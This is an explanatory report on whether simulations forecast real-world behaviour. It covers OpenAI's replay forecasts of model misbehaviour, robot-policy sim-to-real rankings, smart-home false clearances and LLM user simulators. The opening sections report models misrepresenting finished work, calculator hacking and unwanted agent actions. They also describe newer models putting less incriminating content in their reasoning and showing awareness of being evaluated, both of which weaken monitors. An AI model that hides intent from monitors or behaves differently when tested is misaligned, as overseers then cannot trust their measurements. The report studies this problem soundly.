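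The average error with WildChat conversations was 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for recent OpenAI conversations. For most categories, the predicted rate was within a factor of three of the real one. This is surprisingly accurate, given that the WildChat conversations were about two years old and involved much weaker models. But only six of the 20 behaviours changed by more than 2.44x between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so an outside evaluator could expect to notice only the largest changes. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

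Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5x to 3.1x, a difference that could be due to chance.

An outside organisation with access to a model before release could therefore use WildChat to roughly check the developer's claims, such as whether a behaviour occurs in closer to one in 1,000 replies or one in 100,000. Williams and colleagues checked the method only against ChatGPT, which is also the source of the WildChat conversations, so it may work less well for other companies' models. WildChat also contains only chat, and the researchers say evaluators would have to test separately whether public data can forecast the behaviour of agents that use many tools.

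### What the grader can see

The "real rate" in this study is the rate at which GPT-5 flagged real replies, so comparing it with the forecast can't reveal a grading error that affects both equally. Suppose the shop's grading program misses half of all excessive refunds, both in replay and after release. The forecast and the measured rate might both be 2 per cent when the agent actually gives excessive refunds in 4 per cent of conversations.

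This matters most for dishonesty, because the grader often relies on the model's reasoning to show that a false statement was deliberate. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays and 73 of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to put down to chance. But the monitor relies on reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

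GPT-6 Astra also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of these replays, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original sessions, which came from several models. GPT-5.2 had judged replayed chats to be tests no more often than real ones, but that result may not extend to newer models or to coding. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being evaluated, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Stated awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but the models may have recognised some tests without saying so.

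OpenAI does not expect these simulations to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages, and still uses deliberately hostile tests to look for them.

### What later releases would have to show

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included replay forecasts but called the method experimental and its biases sometimes significant. By July, the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company said it would prioritize such checks in future. As of July, GPT-5.4 was still the only release for which it had published both blind forecasts and real rates.

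The July card checks the environment by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2x for harmful content, which was mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5x for dishonesty, where several errors were too large for chance to explain. For coding agents, replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the forecast easier.

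OpenAI also forecast that, in ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content about 40 per cent more often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30 per cent less often. Both changes are smaller than the typical error of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The forecasts could still prove right, because OpenAI compared two simulated rates, which removes any bias the simulations share. But it tested each category separately, at a threshold so lenient that about two in 20 categories would appear to change by chance alone.

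To settle whether replay works, OpenAI would have to keep the simulation and the grader fixed from forecast to measurement, and publish the real rates beside the replay and no-change forecasts. Replay would have to beat the no-change forecast over all categories, including those where little happened, without misses like the one for calculator hacking. At least one of the releases should be a model that people use in clearly new ways, since the GPT-5 series did not test this. People who have not seen the grader's verdicts should also check a sample of replies from before and after release.

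## Do rankings and passes in simulation carry over to physical machines?

OpenAI used replays to forecast how often a model would misbehave, and a few forecasts were wrong by a large factor. Robot developers often don't need an accurate success rate. To choose between two control programs, they only need to know which is better, and a simulator that makes every task too easy may still rank them correctly. Relying on a single simulated pass is more demanding, because the program must also succeed on the real machine in that same case.

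*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that simulators cannot copy real physics exactly and do not need to, because a robust program can score about equally well in simulation and in reality.

### Correlation and rank violations

In robotics, a *policy* is the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Suppose a warehouse has four policies for packing boxes and measures how often each succeeds:

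| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72% |
| B | 70% | 78% |
| C | 40% | 35% |
| D | 20% | 15% |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the real and simulated scores of policy i, and R̄ and S̄ are their averages. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. For the four policies, r is 2,420 / √(2,275 × 2,718), or 0.97. Yet the simulation ranks B above A, so a warehouse that relied on it would install B, which fails 30 per cent of the time, instead of A, which fails 20 per cent of the time.

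Most of the 0.97 comes from the large difference between the two good policies and the two bad ones, which the warehouse may have already known about. For A and B alone, the correlation is −1. The correlation is also unaffected by any error that changes all scores in the same way, so r would still be 0.97 if the simulator halved every score.

*Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how much wrong rankings matter:

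MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × vᵢⱼ)

Here N is the number of policies, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if policies i and j rank in a different order in simulation than in reality, and 0 if the order is the same. For each policy, MMRV takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. A and B each contribute 0.10 and the others nothing, so MMRV is 0.05. If B's real success rate were 50 per cent, MMRV would rise to 0.15. However, averaging makes a mistake at the top count for less when there are many policies. With 20 policies and only A and B swapped, MMRV would be 0.01, although the warehouse would still install the wrong one.

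Researchers also report the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. In the example it is 0.8.

### Early work on navigation and robot arms

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models in a real laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of it. Success rates in the two settings correlated at only 0.18, largely because a flaw in the simulator let robots slide along walls. When the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

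SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests from 2024, extended this approach to robot arms and introduced MMRV. Its developers pasted backgrounds from real photographs behind the simulated objects, and its rankings matched real ones for the policies they tested. But *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER correlates less well with reality for newer policies. SIMPLER also can't test a policy that uses a camera on the robot's wrist, because a pasted background doesn't change as the camera moves.

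### Scanned rooms and generated video

PolaRiS avoids the camera problem by building a three-dimensional copy of a real scene. A user films the scene for a few minutes, and software reconstructs its appearance and shape. Another program generates the objects from photographs, and a physics simulator handles movement and contact. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

Jain and colleagues compared four policies in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs of each policy in each scene. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent on LIBERO, an older hand-built benchmark, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

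PolaRiS ranked the policies reliably only after the researchers had briefly trained each one on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. They suspected that small visual differences, such as missing shadows, were making the policies perform worse in simulation. An experiment that combined real movement with simulated images supported this. The extra training reduces the problem, but the policy tested in simulation is then slightly different from the original.

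*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics simulator with a video model, which generates the next camera images from the robot's latest action. The policy reacts to these images, and the cycle continues for 30 seconds. GPT-4o then scores the video from 0 to 5. The researchers ran eight policies this way, producing 4,186 videos. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real tests run at several sites. When GPT-4o recorded only success or failure, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922, because a policy then got no credit for progress it had made before the video went wrong.

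Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility, and they suggest running such tests before sending robots there. Scores in the edited scenes still correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, but RoboArena tested its robots in ordinary settings. The correlation therefore shows that changing the background had little effect on the simulated ranking. It would be just as high if the real ranking in a nuclear facility were quite different.

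Video models used for this purpose can show a task succeeding when it should have failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos with the outcomes in a physics simulator and found that an existing model tended to show failed grasps as successful. The best-fit line through that model's scores would assign a success rate of about 9 per cent to a policy that never succeeds. Such an error barely affects the correlation, because it raises weak policies' scores without changing their order much.

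A model's measured accuracy can depend as much on what it is compared against as on the model itself. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, an open video model, clearly misranked policies in their real scenes, with an MMRV of 0.22. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 for the same model across five policies, but it compares the model with another simulator.

The AI judges that decide whether a robot has completed its task also make mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 13 such judges. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. If a judge makes errors at the same rate for every policy, its ranking of the policies may still be correct, but its verdict on any single run is much less reliable.

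### What raises the agreement

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares three simulators on the same nine tabletop tasks. (A vision-language-action, or VLA, policy takes images and written instructions.) The researchers tested five policies with four kinds of disturbance, which changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled. They used 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

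| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after training the policies on simulated data | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.015 |

REALM, the best of the three simulators, was also the only one in which the disturbances had the same order of severity as on real robots. There, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes of layout. In VLA-Arena, changes of layout reduced performance the most by far. The researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. This is plausible, but the simulators differ in many other ways, and three are too few to establish why REALM did best.

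The improvement in the last row came from briefly training the policies on demonstrations from the simulator, as in PolaRiS, except that here the demonstrations came from the test tasks themselves. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies became less sensitive to some disturbances, and the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training. Training on more and more simulated data to improve a policy's score could therefore make the test less informative.

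Measurement error in the real scores limits what can be concluded from any of these figures. Each policy had about 45 real runs for each kind of disturbance. At a success rate of 50 per cent, this gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily reverse the order of two policies whose true rates are 10 points apart, and even a perfect simulator would then appear to rank them wrongly.

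### How few policies the correlations rest on

The reliability of a correlation between simulated and real results depends more on the number of policies than on the number of runs. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports a correlation across only three policies, each with five real runs per task. Ordering three policies at random would give the correct order one time in six. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, but it gave the video model each policy's sequence of actions instead of letting the policy react to the generated images. It therefore tested the video model's predictions more than a policy's behaviour in simulation.

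A standard formula gives rough 95 per cent intervals for such correlations:

| Study | Policies | Correlation | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, average scene | 4 | 0.90 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| *A Practical Recipe*, REALM average | 5 | 0.79 | −0.32 to 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 0.98 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

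The first two intervals are for a single result of that size. Agreement across several scenes or disturbances is stronger evidence than a single result, but the same few policies appear each time. The formula also treats the policies as a random sample, although several are from the same family. For example, PolaRiS and *A Practical Recipe* both test π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. RoboWorld's result is the strongest of the four, but it is mainly evidence about existing policies on one type of robot arm. A new policy that exploited a flaw in the video model could still rank too high.

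*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.9686 across 22 pairs of simulated and real scores, which seems to be enough pairs to avoid the problem of small numbers. Each pair comes from a robot performing a task, such as folding a towel or sorting fruit, usually with a policy trained for that task. The correlation therefore shows that tasks that are hard in simulation tend to be hard in reality, but not whether simulation scores can be used to choose between two policies for folding towels.

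Genie Sim is more informative about absolute scores, which measure the average share of a task's stages that the robot completes. Simulated and real scores differed by 4 percentage points on average and by 11 at most, with 30 to 100 runs in each setting. Some of this difference may be chance. If a policy's true success rate were 75 per cent in both settings, two sets of 50 independent runs would typically differ by about 7 points, though scores based on stages vary less. Differences of this size can still change how tasks rank. In reality, one robot scored higher for recognising sizes (0.77) than for folding clothes (0.72), but in simulation it scored lower (0.66 against 0.80).

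The researchers also measured the robots' joints and motors and adjusted the simulator to match. Across 14 of the pairs, this cut the average error from 5.5 to 4.4 points. The error shrank in eight pairs, stayed the same in five and grew in one.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

A developer who needs the real success rate of one policy can use simulation without trusting its scores. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measures the simulator's error in a few cases and corrects for it in the rest:

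estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired cases

Suppose the warehouse simulates 1,000 packing jobs and 70 per cent succeed. It picks 50 jobs at random and repeats them on the real robot. On those 50, the policy succeeds in 68 per cent of jobs in simulation and 60 per cent in reality, so the correction is −8 points and the estimated real success rate for all 1,000 jobs is 62 per cent. The warehouse has to pick the 50 at random, because a correction measured only on easy jobs could be wrong for the others.

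Simulated runs help more when the same jobs tend to succeed in both settings. If the success rates are about equal and the outcomes have a correlation c from job to job, the variance of the correction is 2(1 − c) times the variance of the real outcomes alone. With enough simulated runs to make their own error negligible, this simple version of the method beats real runs alone only if c is above 0.5. Compared with using real runs alone, the warehouse would need 20 per cent fewer real runs for the same precision if c were 0.6, but twice as many if c were zero.

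Badithela and colleagues report that using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent, but they also describe a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. They offer a cautious version of their method that combines its result with one from real runs alone, which limits the loss when the simulator is poor.

A simulator can have a high correlation across policies and still be useless for predicting which jobs will fail. If it matched each policy's true success rate but assigned the failures to jobs at random, it would rank the policies perfectly, and c would be zero. The correlations of 0.9 and above in the earlier studies therefore don't show whether a developer can rely on any particular pass.

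### SimVerity's smart-home trials

In *SimVerity*, published in August 2026, Zhan and colleagues studied individual passes. They ran matching commands in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home, and looked for false clearances, which are commands that pass in the simulator but fail in the home. They tested lights because a failure is harmless, but an agent could switch off an electric heater through a smart plug in much the same way.

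A camera recorded what actually happened. Before each session, its images had to show a distinguishable difference in brightness between the light's on and off states. The researchers discarded two early sessions because dusk or midday light made the difference too small.

In the main experiment, a fixed script switched lights on and off and checked them after a set delay, in some trials only 0.05 seconds. The simulator passed all 240 trials. The real home gave four different answers:

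| What the researchers checked | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| State returned as soon as the command completed | 240 |
| State reported by the home's software after the set delay | 20 |
| Light seen by the camera after the set delay | 42 |
| Final state, once the light had had time to change | 0 |

The 42 failures lasted less than a second, and a check of the final state missed all of them. With delays of up to a quarter of a second, failures occurred only when the script switched a light off. In a smaller pilot, the camera still showed the light on in all five "off" trials checked after 0.1 seconds, although the simulator had passed them and the home's software usually gave the same result.

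For the same commands, the false clearance risk was therefore 17.5 per cent by camera and zero by final state. The camera figure depends on the delays the researchers chose, and more checks at 0.05 seconds would probably have revealed more failures. The final state is enough for someone who wants a lamp off by bedtime, but an agent that checks a light immediately and uses the result to choose its next action needs the earlier states. SimuHome's developers found a similar effect within simulation, where waiting three seconds before checking raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44 to 62 per cent.

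The researchers repeated the comparison with an AI agent that planned its own actions. The camera showed the light in the wrong state in 12 of 32 trials that the simulator had passed, though every final state was correct. A second agent was harder to assess because it did not always take the same actions in both settings. On the real devices, its actions matched the planned ones in 23 of 32 trials.

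### Predicting the failures

To predict false clearances, Zhan and colleagues built a risk profile from the earlier trials. It groups trials by what the researchers checked, whether the light was going on or off, and the route the command took, then estimates a failure rate for each group. They then tested the profile, unchanged, on a new arrangement in which opening or closing a door triggered a lamp. The simulator didn't supply verdicts for this arrangement, so the passes came from the home's real software running with virtual devices.

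In all 11 sessions (132 trials), the profile predicted failures better than a baseline that used only the command's route and the delay. Assuming that every pass was safe gave the worst predictions. But a simple table of each device's usual response time predicted failures better than the profile in seven of the eight later sessions, when the researchers controlled the light with curtains and conditions hardly changed. In the first three sessions, with natural light, the profile did somewhat better than the table, though the difference could be due to chance.

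The simple table's success suggests that the failures are predictable because a particular lamp takes about the same time to respond whenever someone uses it. A developer who has measured that time knows which early checks will fail. The evidence is weaker than the number of trials (132) suggests, because six of the eight later sessions produced identical results in all 12 of their trials. All the prediction trials also took place in one home.

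Zhan and colleagues then tested whether a second simulator could replace the real measurements. They ran 160 of the earlier trials through S5-HES, another smart-home simulator, and its results matched SimuHome's whenever both produced one. S5-HES's clock moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not produce results for the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false clearance risk by camera from 18.75 to 17.5 per cent, entirely because those 40 trials dropped out. S5-HES caught no failures that SimuHome had missed. Agreement between simulators is weak evidence when they may share the same simplification, such as treating a light as changing instantly.

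Trials at two other sites, an office and a second home, produced no false clearances in the software's reports or the final states. The equipment there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it, so the software could not report a change too early. The cameras could not measure times below a second, so the trials did not test for the brief failures. The 42 failures therefore show that a simulated pass can hide a real failure, but not how common this is in other homes.

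### What larger paired trials would settle

A stronger test of rankings would use policies of similar quality from several families, made after the simulator's designers had stopped adjusting it. It would also need many more real runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70 and 75 per cent, researchers need about 1,250 independent runs of each policy, more than *A Practical Recipe* used for all five policies combined. For rates of 70 and 80 per cent, about 290 runs of each would be enough. If simulated rankings matched real ones in such a test, developers could use them to choose between close competitors. The present evidence supports using them only to discard clearly weak policies before testing the rest on real machines.

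If about 300 simulated passes were repeated on real devices and none failed, the false clearance risk would be below 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, provided the trials were independent. Repeated trials with one lamp are not independent, because its response time hardly varies. The trials would have to cover many homes and makes of device, with checks made at the moments when agents actually make them. Researchers could then test whether a risk profile from some homes predicts failures in others. If it doesn't, developers would have to measure each new home before relying on a simulated pass there.

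## Can language models stand in for human users in tests?

Customers are harder to predict than devices such as lamps, because what they write depends on what the agent has just written. Replay avoids this problem by stopping after one reply from the agent, but a test of a whole conversation also needs replies from the customer. In customer-service benchmarks, a user simulator usually writes them.

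### A hidden brief and a final check

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical design. In one task, the user simulator receives a brief that the agent never sees. The simulator plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The brief also describes her as sad, quiet and in debt.

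The user simulator opens the conversation. The agent replies, or uses a tool to look up or change an order, and the simulator sees the replies but not the tool calls. Each new message is partly random, so the wording differs from run to run. When the simulator writes a stop marker, a program checks the final database and the agent's messages. To pass, the database must match the only outcome the brief and the shop's policy allow, which here is a returned bottle and no exchange, and the messages must contain both savings, $54.04 and $41.64.

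Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and looked for ambiguities in those that agents rarely solved, to make sure that each brief led to only one outcome. Having a single correct outcome makes grading simple and objective, but it excludes customers who change their minds or would be happy with more than one result. The database check can also be too easy to pass. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline tasks, presumably because the correct response to many requests was to refuse them.

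Simulated customers cost little, and testers can run the same task with them repeatedly. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.23 per retail task for theirs. GPT-4o, the best agent they tested, solved about 61 per cent of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was below 25 per cent.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated customer may miscalculate or accept a lamp without checking its features, but they argue that real customers do this too and that agents should cope with it. That is a fair reason to include such mistakes, but a test still gives the wrong success rate if simulated customers make them more or less often than real ones.

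### Customers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The first experiment used all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 per cent of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That 8.9-point difference is larger than GPT-4o's 3.5-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo on these tasks in the original τ-bench results, so a developer who tested two agents with different simulated customers could easily pick the wrong one.

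For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. Each participant then played the customer in four of these 18 tasks. The researchers measured the mismatch with an *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so an overestimate at one level cannot cancel an underestimate at another.

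With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of tasks, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, which it never solved with simulated customers, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks it solved 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people.

Chance may explain part of this pattern. Each level had only 15 simulated runs, so the 60 per cent figure has a standard error of about 13 points. The hardest tasks were also chosen because all five simulated runs had failed. A task with a one-in-five success rate will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so even a perfect simulator would make some tasks look harder than they are.

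The differences between groups are less open to this objection, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. These are the figures for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Agent's success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
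| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialects is statistically significant. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. Average success with simulated users was 50 per cent, which is within a point of the overall rate for the first dialect but about 11 points too high for the second. The study cannot separate dialect from race, because all speakers of the first dialect were White and all speakers of the second were Black.

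Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24 per cent of those with people. They blamed the human participant alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would therefore put too much effort into the agent's execution and too little into helping it deal with misunderstandings.

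However, the participants were paid to play customers. Someone returning their own kettle knows which kettle they mean, but a participant can misread the brief. Some of the participants' failures might therefore not happen in a real shop, where the success rate could be higher than 45 per cent. The study shows that simulated customers differ from people given the same brief, but it doesn't directly show how they differ from real customers.

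### An index of likeness to people

Zhou and colleagues, who had 451 people take the customer's place in τ-bench, compared them with 31 simulators. Three separate groups of people did all 165 tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. They combined six scores into a *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + E] / 6

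The four D scores cover style of writing, how customers give information, how they seek clarification, and how they react to errors. E measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Each D score is an average over several features, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If the simulator's value for a feature is M and the human value is H, the score is

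200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 per cent of its messages contained a polite word, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's, which gives a score of 48. The score depends only on the ratio of the larger percentage to the smaller, here 3.2. Because it compares averages, a simulator could score 100 by making every customer moderately polite, even if real customers are either very polite or not polite at all.

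The best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Five rows of the results show that likeness and accurate outcomes do not always go together:

| Who plays the customer | User-Sim Index | Writing style | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 51.6 | 11.1 points |
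| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 17.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 9.6 points |

Of the four models, GPT-4o writes least like a person but has the smallest calibration error, not much larger than the error between groups of people. Because that human error is 8.1 points, even a perfect simulator would not score zero, and Seshadri and colleagues' 15.1 is better compared with 8.1 than with zero.

Most general-purpose simulators made the task too easy. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. In one task, a participant returning an order typed only a name and postcode, then was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained everything in full sentences and finished in three turns.

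The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's grader. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it passed. Neither the participants nor the grader is always right. For example, a customer may be satisfied without knowing that the agent returned the wrong item.

### A good assistant and a bad one

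A simulator built from conversations with the shop's current agent may be accurate only for that agent. In *ConvApparel*, a Google study, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this with what they call *counterfactual validation*. They randomly assigned clothes shoppers to a helpful assistant or to one designed to misunderstand them and search badly. The 897 participants had 4,146 conversations and went back over each turn to record how they had felt. Their average frustration score was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

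The researchers then built simulators using only the conversations with the good assistant and had them talk to the bad one. If a simulator has captured how shoppers respond to poor service, its messages should become more frustrated, as people's did. They compared three kinds:

- One had only a prompt, with instructions such as to leave if it felt too annoyed.
- One also received the three most similar human conversations at each turn.
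- One was a model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

The two simulators that used human conversations expressed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The one with only a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman (2026) in Google's announcement of *ConvApparel*. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a new agent with simulated customers modelled on an old agent's customers. But some people had been frustrated even with the good assistant, so the simulators' data already included a few examples of the behaviour they needed to reproduce.

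All three simulators were still easy to detect. A discriminator separated simulated conversations from human ones with 99 per cent accuracy, and a simple program using only single words and word pairs reached 92 per cent. A simulator can therefore fail the third view's test and still respond to bad service in roughly the right way.

The check covers only one kind of bad assistant. Meshi and colleagues did not try a long-winded or repetitive one, for example. They also used a language model to judge frustration from the text, and its judgements correlated at only about 0.17 with participants' own reports. Human readers did no better, so the check mainly measures the frustration that shoppers put into words.

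### Naturalness, mimicry and coverage

Adding instructions to a simulator's prompt often fixes one difference from human users and worsens another. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The model became less polite, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues limited politeness, calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians and Kenyans, but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians.

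In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) propose a fix called calibrated user embeddings (CUE), which learns from real conversations. One program compresses a conversation into a list of numbers that represents how the customer behaved and wrote. A second turns the list into written instructions for whichever language model plays the customer, and adds example messages from similar people. A third creates new customers by generating lists that resemble those in the training data.

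They separate three kinds of likeness. *Naturalness* is how much simulated conversations look like human ones in general. *Mimicry* is how closely a simulated customer resembles the person it is based on. *Coverage* is how well a set of simulated customers matches the variety of real ones. A simulator that perfectly copied one impatient customer would have high naturalness and mimicry but very low coverage, and the shop would learn nothing from it about customers who are confused or speak another dialect.

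CUE's simulated users mostly resembled real ones, but they covered less of the range of real users than an older method did. On PRISM, a collection of casual conversations with people from many backgrounds, 81 per cent of CUE's conversations were close in style to a human one, more than for any rival. But only 69 per cent of the human conversations had a CUE conversation close to them, compared with 80 per cent for the older method.

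None of these measures shows whether the agent succeeds as often as it would with people. Kantharuban and Mueller tested that separately, using 483 human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. People had a success rate of 61 per cent. The table shows how far the simulated rate was from it for newly generated customers, including those from RealUserSim, which extracts written personas from real conversations:

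| Model playing the customer | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points | 32 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 31 points | 12 points |

CUE was clearly the most accurate simulator with Gemini, but with Llama a plain simulator with no persona was more accurate. Naturalness scores were a poor guide to accuracy. With Gemini, PPol, a rival method, scored 0.89 for naturalness against CUE's 0.57, yet its success rate was off by 34 points. PPol's designers had optimised it for the features that the naturalness score measures, which may explain the high score. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend measuring outcomes directly whenever human data are available.

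### Simulated patients

A shop's agent issues refunds itself, but people who ask a chatbot for medical advice make the final decision themselves, so a test of medical advice depends even more on how well it represents those people. In their Oxford-led study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

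| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do. Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of all conversations, but participants often did not include it in their answers.

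Simulated patients reproduced roughly half of the fall in scores for naming conditions and none of the fall for choosing the right action. They were also poor at predicting which problems people would find difficult. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to the human and simulated scores on the ten problems. A slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose as much as simulated ones. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action. For naming conditions they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores were no use for predicting the human ones.

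These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten problems per model. The simulated patients also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and problem, they either always chose a right action or always chose a wrong one. Newer models might do better as both advisers and patients, but a developer who had relied on these simulations in 2024 would have expected the chatbots to help people much more than they did.

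### Are simulated users good enough to compare agents?

As with robots, a test that is too easy can still rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues accept simulated customers for this purpose, within limits. They suggest using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

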